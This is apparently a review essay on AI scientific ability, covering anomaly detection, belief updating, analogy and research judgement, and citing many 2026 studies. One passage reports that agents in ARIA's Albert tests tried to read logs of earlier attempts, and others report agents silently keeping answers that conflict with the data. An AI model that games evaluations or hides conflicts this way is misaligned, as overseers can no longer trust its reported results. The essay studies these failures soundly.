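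When Mao required an immediate explanation of every failure, the explanations were longest at a failure rate of one in 20, averaging 28 words, and levelled off at 17 to 19 words for the rarest failures. The models' stated confidence rose unevenly, from about 53% at the highest failure rate to between 73% and 90% at the lowest three. But across 210 failures, the pattern was not statistically distinguishable from a flat line. Word count is also a weak measure of how well a model has understood a failure. When the models were not asked for an explanation, they differed in whether they treated the same failure as abnormal.

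### Blaming the experiment

The biologists Dunbar studied checked their methods before they doubted their ideas, and King recommends the same order for AI scientists. A positive control, a test that should give a known response, shows whether the set-up works. Repeating the experiment on different equipment shows whether an effect is real or comes from a faulty instrument. King also advises keeping a record of anomalies that these checks don't explain, because one that recurs in unrelated settings may justify a new line of research.

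AI agents seem unreliable at noticing and explaining anomalies. *InquiTree (2026)*, a test that simulates research based on published papers, sometimes gives agents a plausible but false result. Agents generally repeated more studies as the share of false results rose, but not necessarily the studies with false results. *InquiTree* also tested whether models judged each false result scientifically valid when they saw it alone, outside the research project. It concluded that more context may make detection worse, because agents try to keep their story coherent.

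Agents whose only job is to find errors can help. *DiscoveryAgent (2026)* inflated 25 claims at a time in research that AI agents had done, then had other agents look for them. Auditors running on GPT-5.6 Sol missed some of the false claims even though they had a record of the work. The paper attributes this to the relevant evidence being hard to find in the record. Human auditors would probably have the same trouble.

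The normal room in LongChang tests for the opposite mistake, reporting anomalies that aren't there. The judge, a language model, rejected 13 of the 36 reports on this room because they claimed an altered law or gave an unsupported explanation of ordinary physics. DeepSeek Flash concluded that a grey floor tile had less friction than the rest of the floor because a ball travelled further on it. The ball was already moving before each push, so the comparison was unfair. GPT-6 Astra and four other models had no reports rejected, although some of those four explored so little that they had few chances to make a false claim.

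### Letting the evidence win

Much newer models make a mistake similar to GPT-4's with the P gene. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents 18 questions about data on gene activity in individual cells, such as which gene marks a certain cell type. They then secretly altered the data. In one version they removed the evidence for the right answer. In another they made the data support a different answer, for example by moving a gene's activity to another cell type.

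Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 answered an average of 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When the data contradicted the original answer, they followed the data in only 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

Keeping the original answer is partly reasonable, since a scientist whose data contradicted well-established biology would suspect swapped labels. But the scientist would say so, and in most runs that kept the original answer, the agents never mentioned a conflict.

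Zhang and Li tested this explanation on ten of the questions by replacing every gene's name with a meaningless code. The agents followed the reversed data in 93% of runs, compared with 58% when they could see the names. They could clearly analyse the data, so their knowledge of the genes had probably made them less likely to follow it. Haiku 4.5, the least accurate of the three Claude models, followed reversed data most often (72% of runs, against 59% for Opus 5.5). If this holds more widely, a model that knows more will sometimes be worse at noticing that an accepted belief is wrong.

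Agents also noticed problems without acting on them. When Zhang and Li removed the evidence, the Claude agents wrote in 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, but in most of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. One agent found that the gene it was looking for was missing from the dataset and chose that gene as "the only option left". The multiple-choice format encouraged this. Adding an option for insufficient data more than halved the credit agents got for answers the data no longer supported, although it didn't help when the evidence was reversed.

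Similar behaviour also appears in open-ended research, where forced choices can't explain it. *Into the Unknown (2026)* gave nine agents unsolved research problems, with no time limit and up to five retries. The researchers read 64 of the 105 attempts and found that agents repeatedly accepted results as satisfactory despite contradictory evidence. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery (2026)* argues that an agent pursuing a single objective will tend to discard anomalous results, because nothing rewards it for rethinking the objective. It also points out that people need training before they routinely ask what they would see if they were wrong.

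Agents can change their minds, though. In the room with the red ball, GPT-6 Astra saw the ball stop after a push and inferred that no lasting force acted on it. When the ball started moving again, the model dropped that idea and proposed a force that pauses. But it had formed that belief only a few minutes earlier, whereas the beliefs in Zhang and Li's test came from its training. Giving up a belief from training is closer to what Kuhn had in mind.

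### Working out the cause

Models do best when they are told there is something to explain. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, tested this with a system called Albert, described in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026). Albert explores five virtual worlds, for physics, chemistry, genetics, ecology and causal relationships. Each has three to six instruments and about five rules, which differ from those on Earth. One agent makes the first observations. A "theorist" then proposes several hypotheses, a "director" picks one to test and a "technician" runs the experiment. The cycle repeats until the director judges the theory complete, for up to 24 hours.

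ARIA tested a series of Gemini and GPT models, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the newer ones did much better:

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | All rules but one | All rules |
| Chemistry | All 5 rules | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology, physics and genetics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

The last three worlds contain rules that no model found. ARIA has kept the rules secret so they don't end up in training data, which means outsiders can't tell what made those rules hard.

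ARIA scored generously, counting each model's best run out of three in each world and taking nothing off for false rules, so a model that found three rules and invented two could score the same as one that found three and invented none. Even so, finding all five rules of an unfamiliar chemistry is a large improvement on GPT-4's performance two years earlier. GPT-5.5 can't have looked these rules up, although Rowstron and Chadha worry that worlds built with a model's help may favor models. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts, so ARIA isolated the runs from one another.

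AI seems to have difficulty when the cause of an anomaly is hidden. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann and Smith, 2026) tested 11 leading models in 22 simulated worlds with altered laws of motion. Some worlds had gravity that weakened in an unusual way, and some contained invisible particles that pulled on the visible ones. The strongest models passed only half of the worlds, and they consistently failed when they had to uncover hidden structure. Le Verrier proposed this kind of hidden cause when he explained Uranus's orbit by the pull of an undiscovered planet.

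In LongChang, GPT-6 Astra often fell short at this last step. Its experiments supported what it claimed in 41 of 42 runs, but it identified the full law in only eight. In one room, it showed that two red balls attracted each other but did not establish how the force changed with distance or whether it also acted on other red balls. Claude Opus 5 identified the right law in seven runs, but its experiments never supported everything it claimed. More turns would not have helped GPT-6 Astra, which stopped after about 40 whether its limit was 100 or 500.

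GPT-6 Astra was much better at choosing between explanations once it had them. In one room, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. Either the balls were swapping colours or each was flipping to the other colour. GPT-6 Astra collided two red balls, which would stay red if they swapped and turn blue if they flipped. They stayed red, so the balls were swapping colours.

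Yang and colleagues did not test people in these rooms, so nobody knows whether a person with the same controls would score above 16.7%. Scientists don't usually have to state a complete law after a hundred moves, and Röntgen didn't know what X-rays were when he announced them.

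## Can AI find an idea by analogy?

People often explain a puzzle by borrowing from something they already understand, as astronomers did when they proposed Vulcan on the model of Neptune. The standard account of how the borrowing works comes from the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*. In this theory, a person knows the familiar case, called the base, as a set of objects with two sorts of facts attached. An attribute describes one object ("the sun is yellow"). A relation connects two or more ("the planet revolves around the sun"). To apply the base to the puzzling case, called the target, people do three things:

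1. Pair each object in the base with an object in the target.
2. Drop the attributes.
3. Carry over the relations, preferring those that depend on one another to isolated ones.

Gentner (2025) reports general agreement among researchers that analogy involves this process, although she is describing her own theory.

### The atom and the solar system

In 1911 the physicist Ernest Rutherford proposed that an atom has a tiny, heavy nucleus with electrons around it. Gentner's main example compares this atom to the solar system. The sun corresponds to the nucleus and a planet to an electron.

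| Solar system | Atom | Carried over? |
|---|---|---|
| The planet is some distance from the sun | The electron is some distance from the nucleus | Yes |
| The sun attracts the planet | The nucleus attracts the electron | Yes |
| The planet revolves around the sun | The electron revolves around the nucleus | Yes |
| The sun is more massive than the planet | The nucleus is more massive than the electron | Yes |
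| The sun is hotter than the planet | | No |
| The sun is yellow | | No |

Colour drops out because it is an attribute. "Hotter than" is a relation, just like "more massive than", so something else must exclude it. Gentner's answer is that the four surviving relations form a system, which she writes as equations. For a sun of mass M and a planet of mass m at a distance R:

F = GMm/R² = m × a(planet) = M × a(sun)

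Here F is the force, G is a constant and a is acceleration. For the atom, the electric charges Q and q replace the masses in the force, and another constant, k, replaces G:

F = kQq/R² = m × a(electron) = M × a(nucleus)

Changing one quantity affects the others. If the attraction weakens, the distance grows. If the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would orbit it. Temperature doesn't appear in the equations, so the difference in heat isn't carried over in the analogy.

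The equations also let us predict something about atoms without observing it first. The planet pulls on the sun as hard as the sun pulls on the planet, so the sun wobbles slightly. The nucleus should therefore wobble too, and a heavier one should wobble less. Combined with Niels Bohr's later rules for electron orbits, this means that hydrogen with a nucleus twice as heavy should give off light at wavelengths about 0.027% shorter. Harold Urey and his colleagues looked for that shift in 1931 and found it, which is how they discovered deuterium, or heavy hydrogen.

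Electrons cannot orbit a nucleus the way planets orbit the sun. An electron carries a charge, and according to nineteenth-century physics a charge moving in a circle gives off light. An orbiting electron would therefore lose energy and spiral into the nucleus within about a hundred-billionth of a second, whereas a planet loses almost no energy. Electrons also repel one another, unlike planets, which attract. In 1913 Bohr avoided the energy problem by simply assuming that electrons in certain orbits do not radiate, and physicists abandoned planet-like orbits in the 1920s.

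### Analogy and recombination

Recombination joins two facts through something they share. Swanson, for example, linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome through blood viscosity. Rutherford's analogy instead matches objects in two subjects that have none in common, with the electron in an atom corresponding to a planet in the solar system.

The shared link gave Swanson a direct reason to expect fish oil to help, whereas the solar system gives no such reason to expect anything of an atom, because planets have no influence on electrons. An analogy only suggests what to look for, but it can suggest a whole set of connected relations, including some that nobody has thought to check in the target.

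The bridges that Chen and colleagues often found among AI ideas aren't necessarily analogies, because proposing to combine two methods doesn't transfer a structure from one to the other.

### How scientists use analogy

Distant analogies such as Rutherford's dominate the histories, but they were rare in the biology laboratories that Kevin Dunbar observed. Dunbar, in *How scientists think*, counted 99 analogies at 16 meetings:

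- 40 compared things within the same organism, mostly with earlier experiments the speaker remembered.
- 57 drew on another organism, for example comparing the Ebola virus with the herpes virus.
- 2 came from outside biology. One compared a chance laboratory result to a monkey typing Shakespeare.

Scientists used 23 of the analogies to form a hypothesis, and these tended to come from other organisms. They used the two non-biological analogies only to explain a point to colleagues. Many of the useful comparisons came from computer searches. In 31 of the 57 cases involving another organism, the biologists had searched a database for a gene with a similar sequence and inferred that their own gene might do the same job. The robot Adam later used this method to match genes with enzymes.

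Dunbar adds that some historians doubt the solar system played any part in Rutherford's discovery. Scientists may choose a striking comparison afterwards to explain the result. When Dunbar interviewed the biologists after meetings, they rarely remembered the ordinary analogies they had just used.

Sixteen meetings in one field can't show that distant analogies never matter, since great discoveries are rare too. Salvador Luria credited a slot machine with helping him work out how bacteria become resistant to a virus. If resistance arises by chance before the virus arrives, most cultures should contain few resistant bacteria and an occasional one should contain a huge number, like a jackpot. If the virus causes the resistance, the numbers should be similar in every culture. Luria and Max Delbrück found the jackpots in 1943. But Luria published the slot machine story about forty years later,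 so Dunbar's caution applies to it too.

### Do language models follow relations?

The argument about language models began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), by the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 puzzles such as "If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become?" Most people answer "i j k m". GPT-3 beat the average of 57 students on most types of letter puzzle.

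A model may have read many puzzles like this. To test whether that explained the result, Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the relations in the puzzles but reordered the alphabet or replaced it with symbols, and told people and models the new order. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about as well with the changed alphabets as with the normal one, but the models did much worse with the changed ones. On the hardest puzzles, people and models both did badly (people 26%, GPT-4 20%).

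Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the models' weakness was counting. To find the letter two places after "k" in a scrambled alphabet, a solver has to locate "k" and count along the list, and language models of the time counted poorly. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it used code to look up positions and did about as well as people.

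This is a good answer for the letters, although it rests on only 120 puzzles. It doesn't cover another of Lewis and Mitchell's tests, which used a grid of digits with one missing, normally in the bottom right corner. When they moved the gap, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could say where the gap was, so it had read the layout correctly. Replacing the digits with symbols barely changed its accuracy. Familiarity with the usual format probably explains the drop from moving the gap better than counting does.

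Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, wrote new puzzles that models were unlikely to have seen. In one, "horse" goes with four stars, "ant" with six exclamation marks and "chicken" with two. The solver has to notice that the number of marks is the number of legs and that stars mean mammals, so "human" gets two stars. The best model matched people on these puzzles. But in a related set, reordering the rows or adding an irrelevant one hurt the models' performance more than people's.

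The scrambled alphabet is now easy for the strongest systems. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five newer models the puzzles from Webb's reply:

| | Letters one place apart | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
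| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| People in the 2024 study | | 51.5% |

GPT-5.4's result shows that at least one language model can solve altered analogies. The test used one fixed alphabet that had been public for about two years, so some contamination is possible, but that wouldn't explain why the other models did so much worse. Their failures were also oddly specific. For example, Qwen3.8-27B correctly repaired a faulty sequence only 3% of the time when the letters were two places apart.

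Analogies between stories are closer to those used in science than analogies between letters are. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) cites a test in which models matched stories well when both the wording and the underlying structure were similar, but struggled when only the structure was. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) examined models' inner workings and found that they often represent the relation between two things but have difficulty applying it. When the researchers replaced the first pair in analogies a model had got wrong with a pair from an analogy it had got right, the model's behaviour changed in at most 38.4% of cases.

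All these tests give the solver both the base and the target of the analogy. Rutherford's puzzle did not include the solar system, so a high score shows that a model can map an analogy but not that it would have thought of one.

### Analogies supplied by a machine

Tools can help scientists find analogies. Kang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Scientific Creativity with an Analogical Search Engine*, built a search engine over 1.7 million papers. Software identified each paper's purpose (the problem it solves) and mechanism (how it solves it). The search engine returned papers with a similar purpose but a different mechanism, whereas an ordinary one would return the closest overall matches.

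Researchers with PhD-level training tried the analogy search on their own problems. The most useful papers matched a problem's general purpose but not its details, and the researchers got new ideas by adapting these papers rather than copying them. One participant wanted to move heat out of semiconductors. An ordinary search would suggest adjusting the material, while a more distant result could suggest tiny fins that absorb heat and turn it into motion. In the first version, people had to remove plainly irrelevant results, which made up about a quarter of the total. A later version didn't need this manual filtering.

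In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) had a model do every step of reasoning by analogy. It listed the objects and relations in a biomedical problem, found another field with matching relations, and searched that field for a solution. For example, finding the source of a signal inside the brain resembles finding the source of an earthquake, because in both cases waves travel through uneven material to sensors on the outside. Seismologists compare pairs of nearby earthquakes so that errors caused by the unknown rock cancel out, and the model proposed doing the same for brain signals.

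Across 50 problems, a language model checked the proposals against the literature and judged this share of them novel:

| | Asked for a solution | Asked to look in other fields | Asked to build an analogy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.8% | 27.2% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6% | 37.9% | 68.8% |

Human raters also found the analogy-based solution more novel than one from the middle column 78% of the time, and judged it a reasonable approach 67% of the time.

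Shen and colleagues then tested one solution for each of four problems, and all four worked. One treated cells that respond differently to a drug like consumers who respond differently to an economic policy, and borrowed a statistical model that sorts a population into hidden groups. Adding this model to an existing method cut one measure of error from 1.65 to 0.13. Another solution predicted how short stretches of genetic material behave as drugs, using a technique from chess programs, which value a piece according to the square it is on.

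These are real improvements, but the team chose one promising solution per problem, so the four successes are little evidence of how often such proposals fail. A statistician might have tried hidden groups without thinking of consumers. All four are also methods for analysing data, and none explains something puzzling, as a meaningful hypothesis must.

### Does wide reading help?

People often argue that models should excel at distant analogies because their training text ranges more widely than any person's reading. Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, estimate that a person meets at most about 1.7 billion words by the age of 60, while three of the models they tested had 15 to 18 trillion tokens of training data each.

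Their experiment gives the argument some support. They asked 140 people and seven models from 2024 and 2025 to invent features for everyday products. Some had to start from an unmet need, and others had to borrow from a random source, such as a cactus for a backpack. Other people rated the ideas from 1 to 5. A random source raised the originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93. On average, it did not make the models' ideas more original, but these were already more original than people's. The two best models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, gained only from sources in the more distant half. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models already reach moderately distant ideas unaided.

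The models also used the sources more in the way Gentner describes. Given a pickle and a car, many people proposed green, bumpy paint, while a model proposed capsules of brine that seal scratches. Among the most original borrowed ideas, people's were much less useful than the models'. However, one of the researchers scored the depth of borrowing by hand, the people were not experts, and inventing a car feature is very different from explaining an anomaly.

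Shen's results show that reading about many fields is not enough to make a model draw on them. When the team asked for solutions from other fields, 150 answers to a problem typically drew on only seven or eight, even though the models knew about many more. A language model tends to make connections that are common in text, and a fruitful analogy that nobody has drawn hardly appears there at all. Gentner noticed a similar obstacle in people. The comparisons that come to mind most easily share surface features and tend to explain the least. After reading about a hawk who gives a hunter her feathers so that he stops attacking her, people are more often reminded of another story about a bird than of one about a small country that appeases its neighbour, although they agree that the story about the country is the better match.

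Making the model state the relations first avoided part of this problem, and training can also help. In *Cross-Pollination Retrieval*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 1,300 research problems that scientists had tackled by borrowing an idea from another topic. For example, the diffusion model, a type of image generator, took its method from the physics of systems moving between states of equilibrium. Search software had to find the paper the idea came from among 150 decoys. The best existing tool put it in the top ten 26% of the time, against about 7% for guessing. Extra training on pairs of problems and source papers raised this to up to 70%, and a language model that compared the papers directly reached 81%.

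### Telling a fruitful match from a false one

That 81% is the best evidence here that a 2026 model can recognise a useful distant idea, not only find one. But in every case the borrowing had already worked and been published, perhaps in the model's training text. A scientist with a new problem has millions of papers to search instead of 151, and the right answer may not be in any of them.

Structural matches are also very common. Jung and colleagues count two problems as analogous if at least two objects correspond and one relation holds in both, so "one state turns into another" would link chemistry, weather and accounting. They therefore also require that the borrowed idea help to solve the problem. A difference in topic isn't a reliable sign of a usable analogy either. When scientists cited a paper on a different topic, about nine times in ten it failed the test for a usable analogy,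 mostly because it was only background.

*Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025) reports an experiment on business strategy in which GPT-4 almost never missed a relevant analogy, which is the easier half of the task, but often accepted wrong ones. People seldom accepted a wrong analogy but often missed the right one. GPT-4 is now old, but any system that accepts too many wrong matches will have the same problem when good ones are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that five of 1,000 possible matches are fruitful. A system that accepts all five and only 10% of the rest ends up with about 105 matches, of which 100 are useless. A cautious expert who accepts two of the five and 1% of the rest has only 12 to test, but misses three good ideas.

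Better mapping would not remove false hypotheses, because an analogy can map perfectly and still lead to a wrong conclusion, as with the supposed planet Vulcan. Gentner treats whether an analogy is correct and whether its structure fits as separate questions.

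## Can AI tell which hypothesis is worth pursuing?

A laboratory that can run only one experiment gets little from a list of a thousand hypotheses until someone judges which one is worth testing. Le Verrier made this kind of judgement when he decided which explanation for Uranus's drift deserved months of calculation.

### What a good judge is worth

A simple model shows how judgement trades off against quantity. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that an average idea has quality 0 and about one in 740 reaches 3. A judge scores every idea on the same scale, and the scores have a correlation of r with true quality. Each idea's quality is then

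Q = r × S + √(1 − r²) × Z

S is the score, and Z is the part of an idea's quality that the judge missed, which averages zero at every score. E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve. The highest-scoring of n ideas has an expected score of E(n), so its expected quality is r × E(n).

| Ideas | E(n) | Best pick, r = 0.35 | Best pick, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
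| 100 | 2.51 | 0.88 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.13 | 2.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.70 | 3.40 |

The weaker judge's pick from a thousand ideas has an expected quality of 1.13, compared with 1.08 for the better judge's pick from only ten, so better judgement can nearly offset a hundredfold difference in quantity. The weaker judge's correlation of 0.35 is the highest that Bao and colleagues found between an LLM judge and scientists' ratings, and the better judge's 0.7 is invented.

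The model is only an illustration, and several of its assumptions are doubtful. It treats quality as a single number on a bell curve, but if a few ideas are worth thousands of times more than the rest, a large pool matters more than it does in the model. It also assumes that the judge can tell excellent ideas from good ones as reliably as average ones from bad, that the two pools have the same average quality, and that the ideas are independent. AI ideas often aren't independent, as the many near-duplicates from Si's agent showed.

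Most studies report how often a judge picks the better of two ideas. In this model, a judge picks the better of a random pair with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. A judge with r = 0.35 gets 61% of pairs right, and one with r = 0.7 gets 75%.

### Do language models know what is new?

Novelty should be the easiest part of an idea's value to judge, because it depends only on what people have already published. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) tested this on research questions. They reconstructed the questions behind 746 computer science papers, then gave models the earlier work that had inspired each paper and asked them to propose five questions. In 50 cases, two experts and two language models compared the published question with the best of GPT-5.5's five and chose the less obvious one. The experts didn't know which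 question was the published one.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the published question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Second expert | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts noted that many of the AI questions were phrased as research gaps but were narrow and stayed close to the background papers. The LLM judges could detect this when asked about it directly. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how closely a question follows a single source, Gemini gave the published questions 0.47 and GPT-5.5's questions 1.35. The judges' instructions may therefore have caused part of their failure. The human questions also had an advantage because they came from highly cited papers.

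How well AI judges ideas depends heavily on its instructions. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on pairs of ideas that should have been easy to judge. One idea in each pair came from a top-rated submission to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, and reviewers had praised its originality. The other came either from a low-rated submission whose originality reviewers had disputed or from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote it in a single attempt.

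One prompt included a sentence saying that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. When the team deleted that sentence, GPT-5.4's accuracy as a judge fell by 52.6 points, to below 50%, on the pairs with AI-written ideas. Its verdict changed on 55.8% of those pairs, so at least one set of verdicts is unreliable, whatever the right answers are.

Letting the judges reason more and search the literature helped little. One judge called an idea novel, then dismissed it after reading papers that presented its two ingredients separately. By that standard, Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome would not have been novel either. Some judging was better, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring about 89 out of 100 on a balanced measure of accuracy when it assessed ideas one at a time. But when the team used LLM judges to compare two idea-writing systems, rewording the prompt shifted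 the share of wins by up to 29 points. Claims that a system's ideas are more novel are therefore weak if only a language model has judged the ideas.

A novelty check can also be too strict. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) audited seven existing checks, most of them from AI research systems. They disguised 2026 papers as 380 new proposals and ran each check with and without the original paper available for comparison. They also collected 400 AI-written ideas that were new when judged against earlier papers and that researchers later published, at least in part. The table shows three of the seven checks and the team's own, ClaimNov.

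| Check | Copies caught, of 380 | Rejected with the original removed, of 380 | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si's 2024 agent | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| The AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| CoI-Agent, an idea-writing system | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The check from Si's agent caught every copy because it rejected nearly everything. In the earlier plagiarism study, the same check passed almost everything. Liu's team used a newer model as the judge and a different set of papers for comparison, which probably explains the difference.

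ClaimNov splits a proposal into two or three claims, rates from 1 to 5 how fully earlier papers cover each one, and passes the results to a judge. This lets it keep a proposal that builds a new claim on an old one. It rejected 1.5% of the later-published ideas, compared with 11.8% when the judge saw only the abstracts of similar papers. The comparison probably favors ClaimNov because its developers also designed the test. Its lead over CoI-Agent on whole proposals was within the margin of error.

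Even a perfect novelty check would not identify ideas worth pursuing. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had an older model, Llama 3.3, write ideas using only literature from before June 2023, then looked for similar papers from the next 30 months. An idea scored highly if it resembled a paper that was widely cited or appeared at a leading conference. Among the 100 ideas written with a literature search, those that an LLM judge rated more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29), and those it rated more feasible tended to score higher (0.25). The lower scores for novel ideas are partly a result of the design, because an idea that nobody else had cannot match a later paper. Jiang acknowledges that the measure rewards conformity.

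### Agents that choose their own questions

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, left the choice of problem almost entirely to agents. A person set the general area in a sentence or two, and the agent proposed questions, picked one, did the research and wrote the paper.

In 13 trial runs, the general area Fujimura gave the agent had a large effect on the questions it proposed. When he set the area to computer science, 7 of one run's 15 candidate questions were about compression, storage or caching, topics that resembled the limits the instructions had placed on the agent's own computer. After he replaced the area with a sentence suggesting societal problems, 14 of 15 candidates were about society.

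He then froze the system and reported five runs in a row, all with GPT-6.1 Sol. The agent worked as follows:

1. It wrote down the first three questions that came to mind and marked them as obvious.
2. It listed recent technologies and looked for fields where each could make a new judgment possible.
3. It discarded questions with no public data to check the answer, or whose answer followed from definitions.
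4. It scored the rest for qualities such as impact, novelty and unpredictability, and sent the top five to GPT-6 Astra for criticism.

The five runs produced 77 candidate questions. GPT-6 Astra's criticism improved the methods but never changed which question the agent chose. Four of the five chosen studies used the same type of satellite data, although no run could see the others. One asked whether the data could help match wetlands that flood in similar ways. Two AI reviewers from other model families scored the finished papers' novelty at 3.0 and 2.2 out of 5 on average. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. Fujimura concludes that the system's weakest point is choosing a question whose answer matters and isn't built into the design. Five runs is a small sample, and no human has graded the papers.

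*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested agents' judgement more directly by running the experiments they ranked last as well as first. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, estimated each one's chance of passing a threshold the model had set, and ranked them. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three models audited the results.

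The agents had plenty of decent ideas but found it harder to choose among them. The auditors judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way few researchers would have thought of. An agent's first choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it did so more often than the experiment the agent had written first. The agents' forecasts were also no more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the five proposals. The auditors were themselves language models, so their judgments of value may have the same faults as the agents'.

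AI developers seem to have reached a similar view. Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment in which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found no evidence that any of four leading laboratories relied on AI agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

### Training a model to have taste

Researchers have also tried to teach models judgement. Bao's team trained one on scientists' ratings, which are expensive to collect. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) instead used citations, which are free. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had far more citations than the other. A model read the titles and abstracts of both papers, reasoned about them and picked one. During training, it was rewarded for choosing the more cited paper.

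This training raised the accuracy of an open model, Qwen3-30B, from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the much stronger GPT-5.4 (81.6%). The trained model, SciJudge, did just as well on papers published in 2025, after its training data ended. Its advantage also held when both papers came from the same researcher, so it wasn't only recognising famous authors or institutions.

Another test makes these results look less impressive. *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduced papers to anonymous research plans and paired plans on very similar topics. SciJudge picked the more cited idea 60.6% of the time and the one that conference reviewers preferred only 51.6% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Part of its earlier success may have come from recognising popular topics, an advantage this test removes.

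Xin and colleagues trained their own model on a mix of reviews, citations and artificial examples. When comparing two ideas, its best version agreed with reviewers 67.8% of the time and picked the more cited idea 72.4% of the time. In the bell-curve model, those figures correspond to r values of about 0.53 and 0.65. The true values are probably lower, because the test left out pairs with nearly equal scores, which are the hardest to order.

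The same model agreed with experts in 98% to 100% of the pairs where they preferred a human idea to an AI one. This score is suspiciously high, because the model's training data included pairs of human and AI ideas, so it may have learned to recognise AI writing.

Li and Jacobson (2026), in *MIRAI*, used a paper's title, abstract and date to predict how many citations it would collect over five years. For papers from early 2021, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.62. That looks close to the better judge's result in the table, but Li and Jacobson did not adjust for field, so a model can score well partly by knowing that papers in some subjects attract more citations.

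An experiment's result is a better test of whether an idea works than citations, which measure attention. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could predict which of two competing ideas for the same goal would perform better. Models of the time, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even with access to relevant papers.

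*SciPredict* (2026) tested whether models and human experts could predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. Models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and experts about 20%. But the experts were better at judging which outcomes they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered least predictable without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time however confident they were. A scientist who can tell which results are predictable can skip those experiments and spend the money on the uncertain ones.

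### Are people any better?

Human judgement is not good enough to set an obvious standard for AI to meet. The two experts who compared research questions agreed only 60% of the time. In Si's 2024 study, half of the reviewers could barely predict which ideas the other half would rank highly. People are also conservative. In Bao's survey, scientists favoured hypotheses close to their own published ones.

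Disagreement can be fixed cheaply by averaging. If k judges each have a correlation of r with true quality and make independent mistakes, their average score has a correlation of

r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/k)

Seven judges who each have r = 0.35 reach r = 0.70 together, so a panel of mediocre reviewers can judge well if its members make different errors.

Averaging many judgements does not remove conservatism, because everyone leans the same way. Language models also share biases. In the research-question study, both LLM judges favoured GPT-5.5's questions, while both experts favoured the published ones. Tournaments such as Co-Scientist's repeat a model's comparisons many times, which reduces random errors but not the model's biases. Human and AI judges probably have different biases, so a mixed panel might do better than either alone, but none of these studies tested one.

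A model trained on citations or reviews may also learn what is fashionable. In one example from Tong and colleagues, SciJudge correctly predicted which of two 2025 papers would be cited more, reasoning that training algorithms stay relevant for longer than methods of preparing data. That is a sensible guess about what readers will want, but it isn't evidence that either paper is right.

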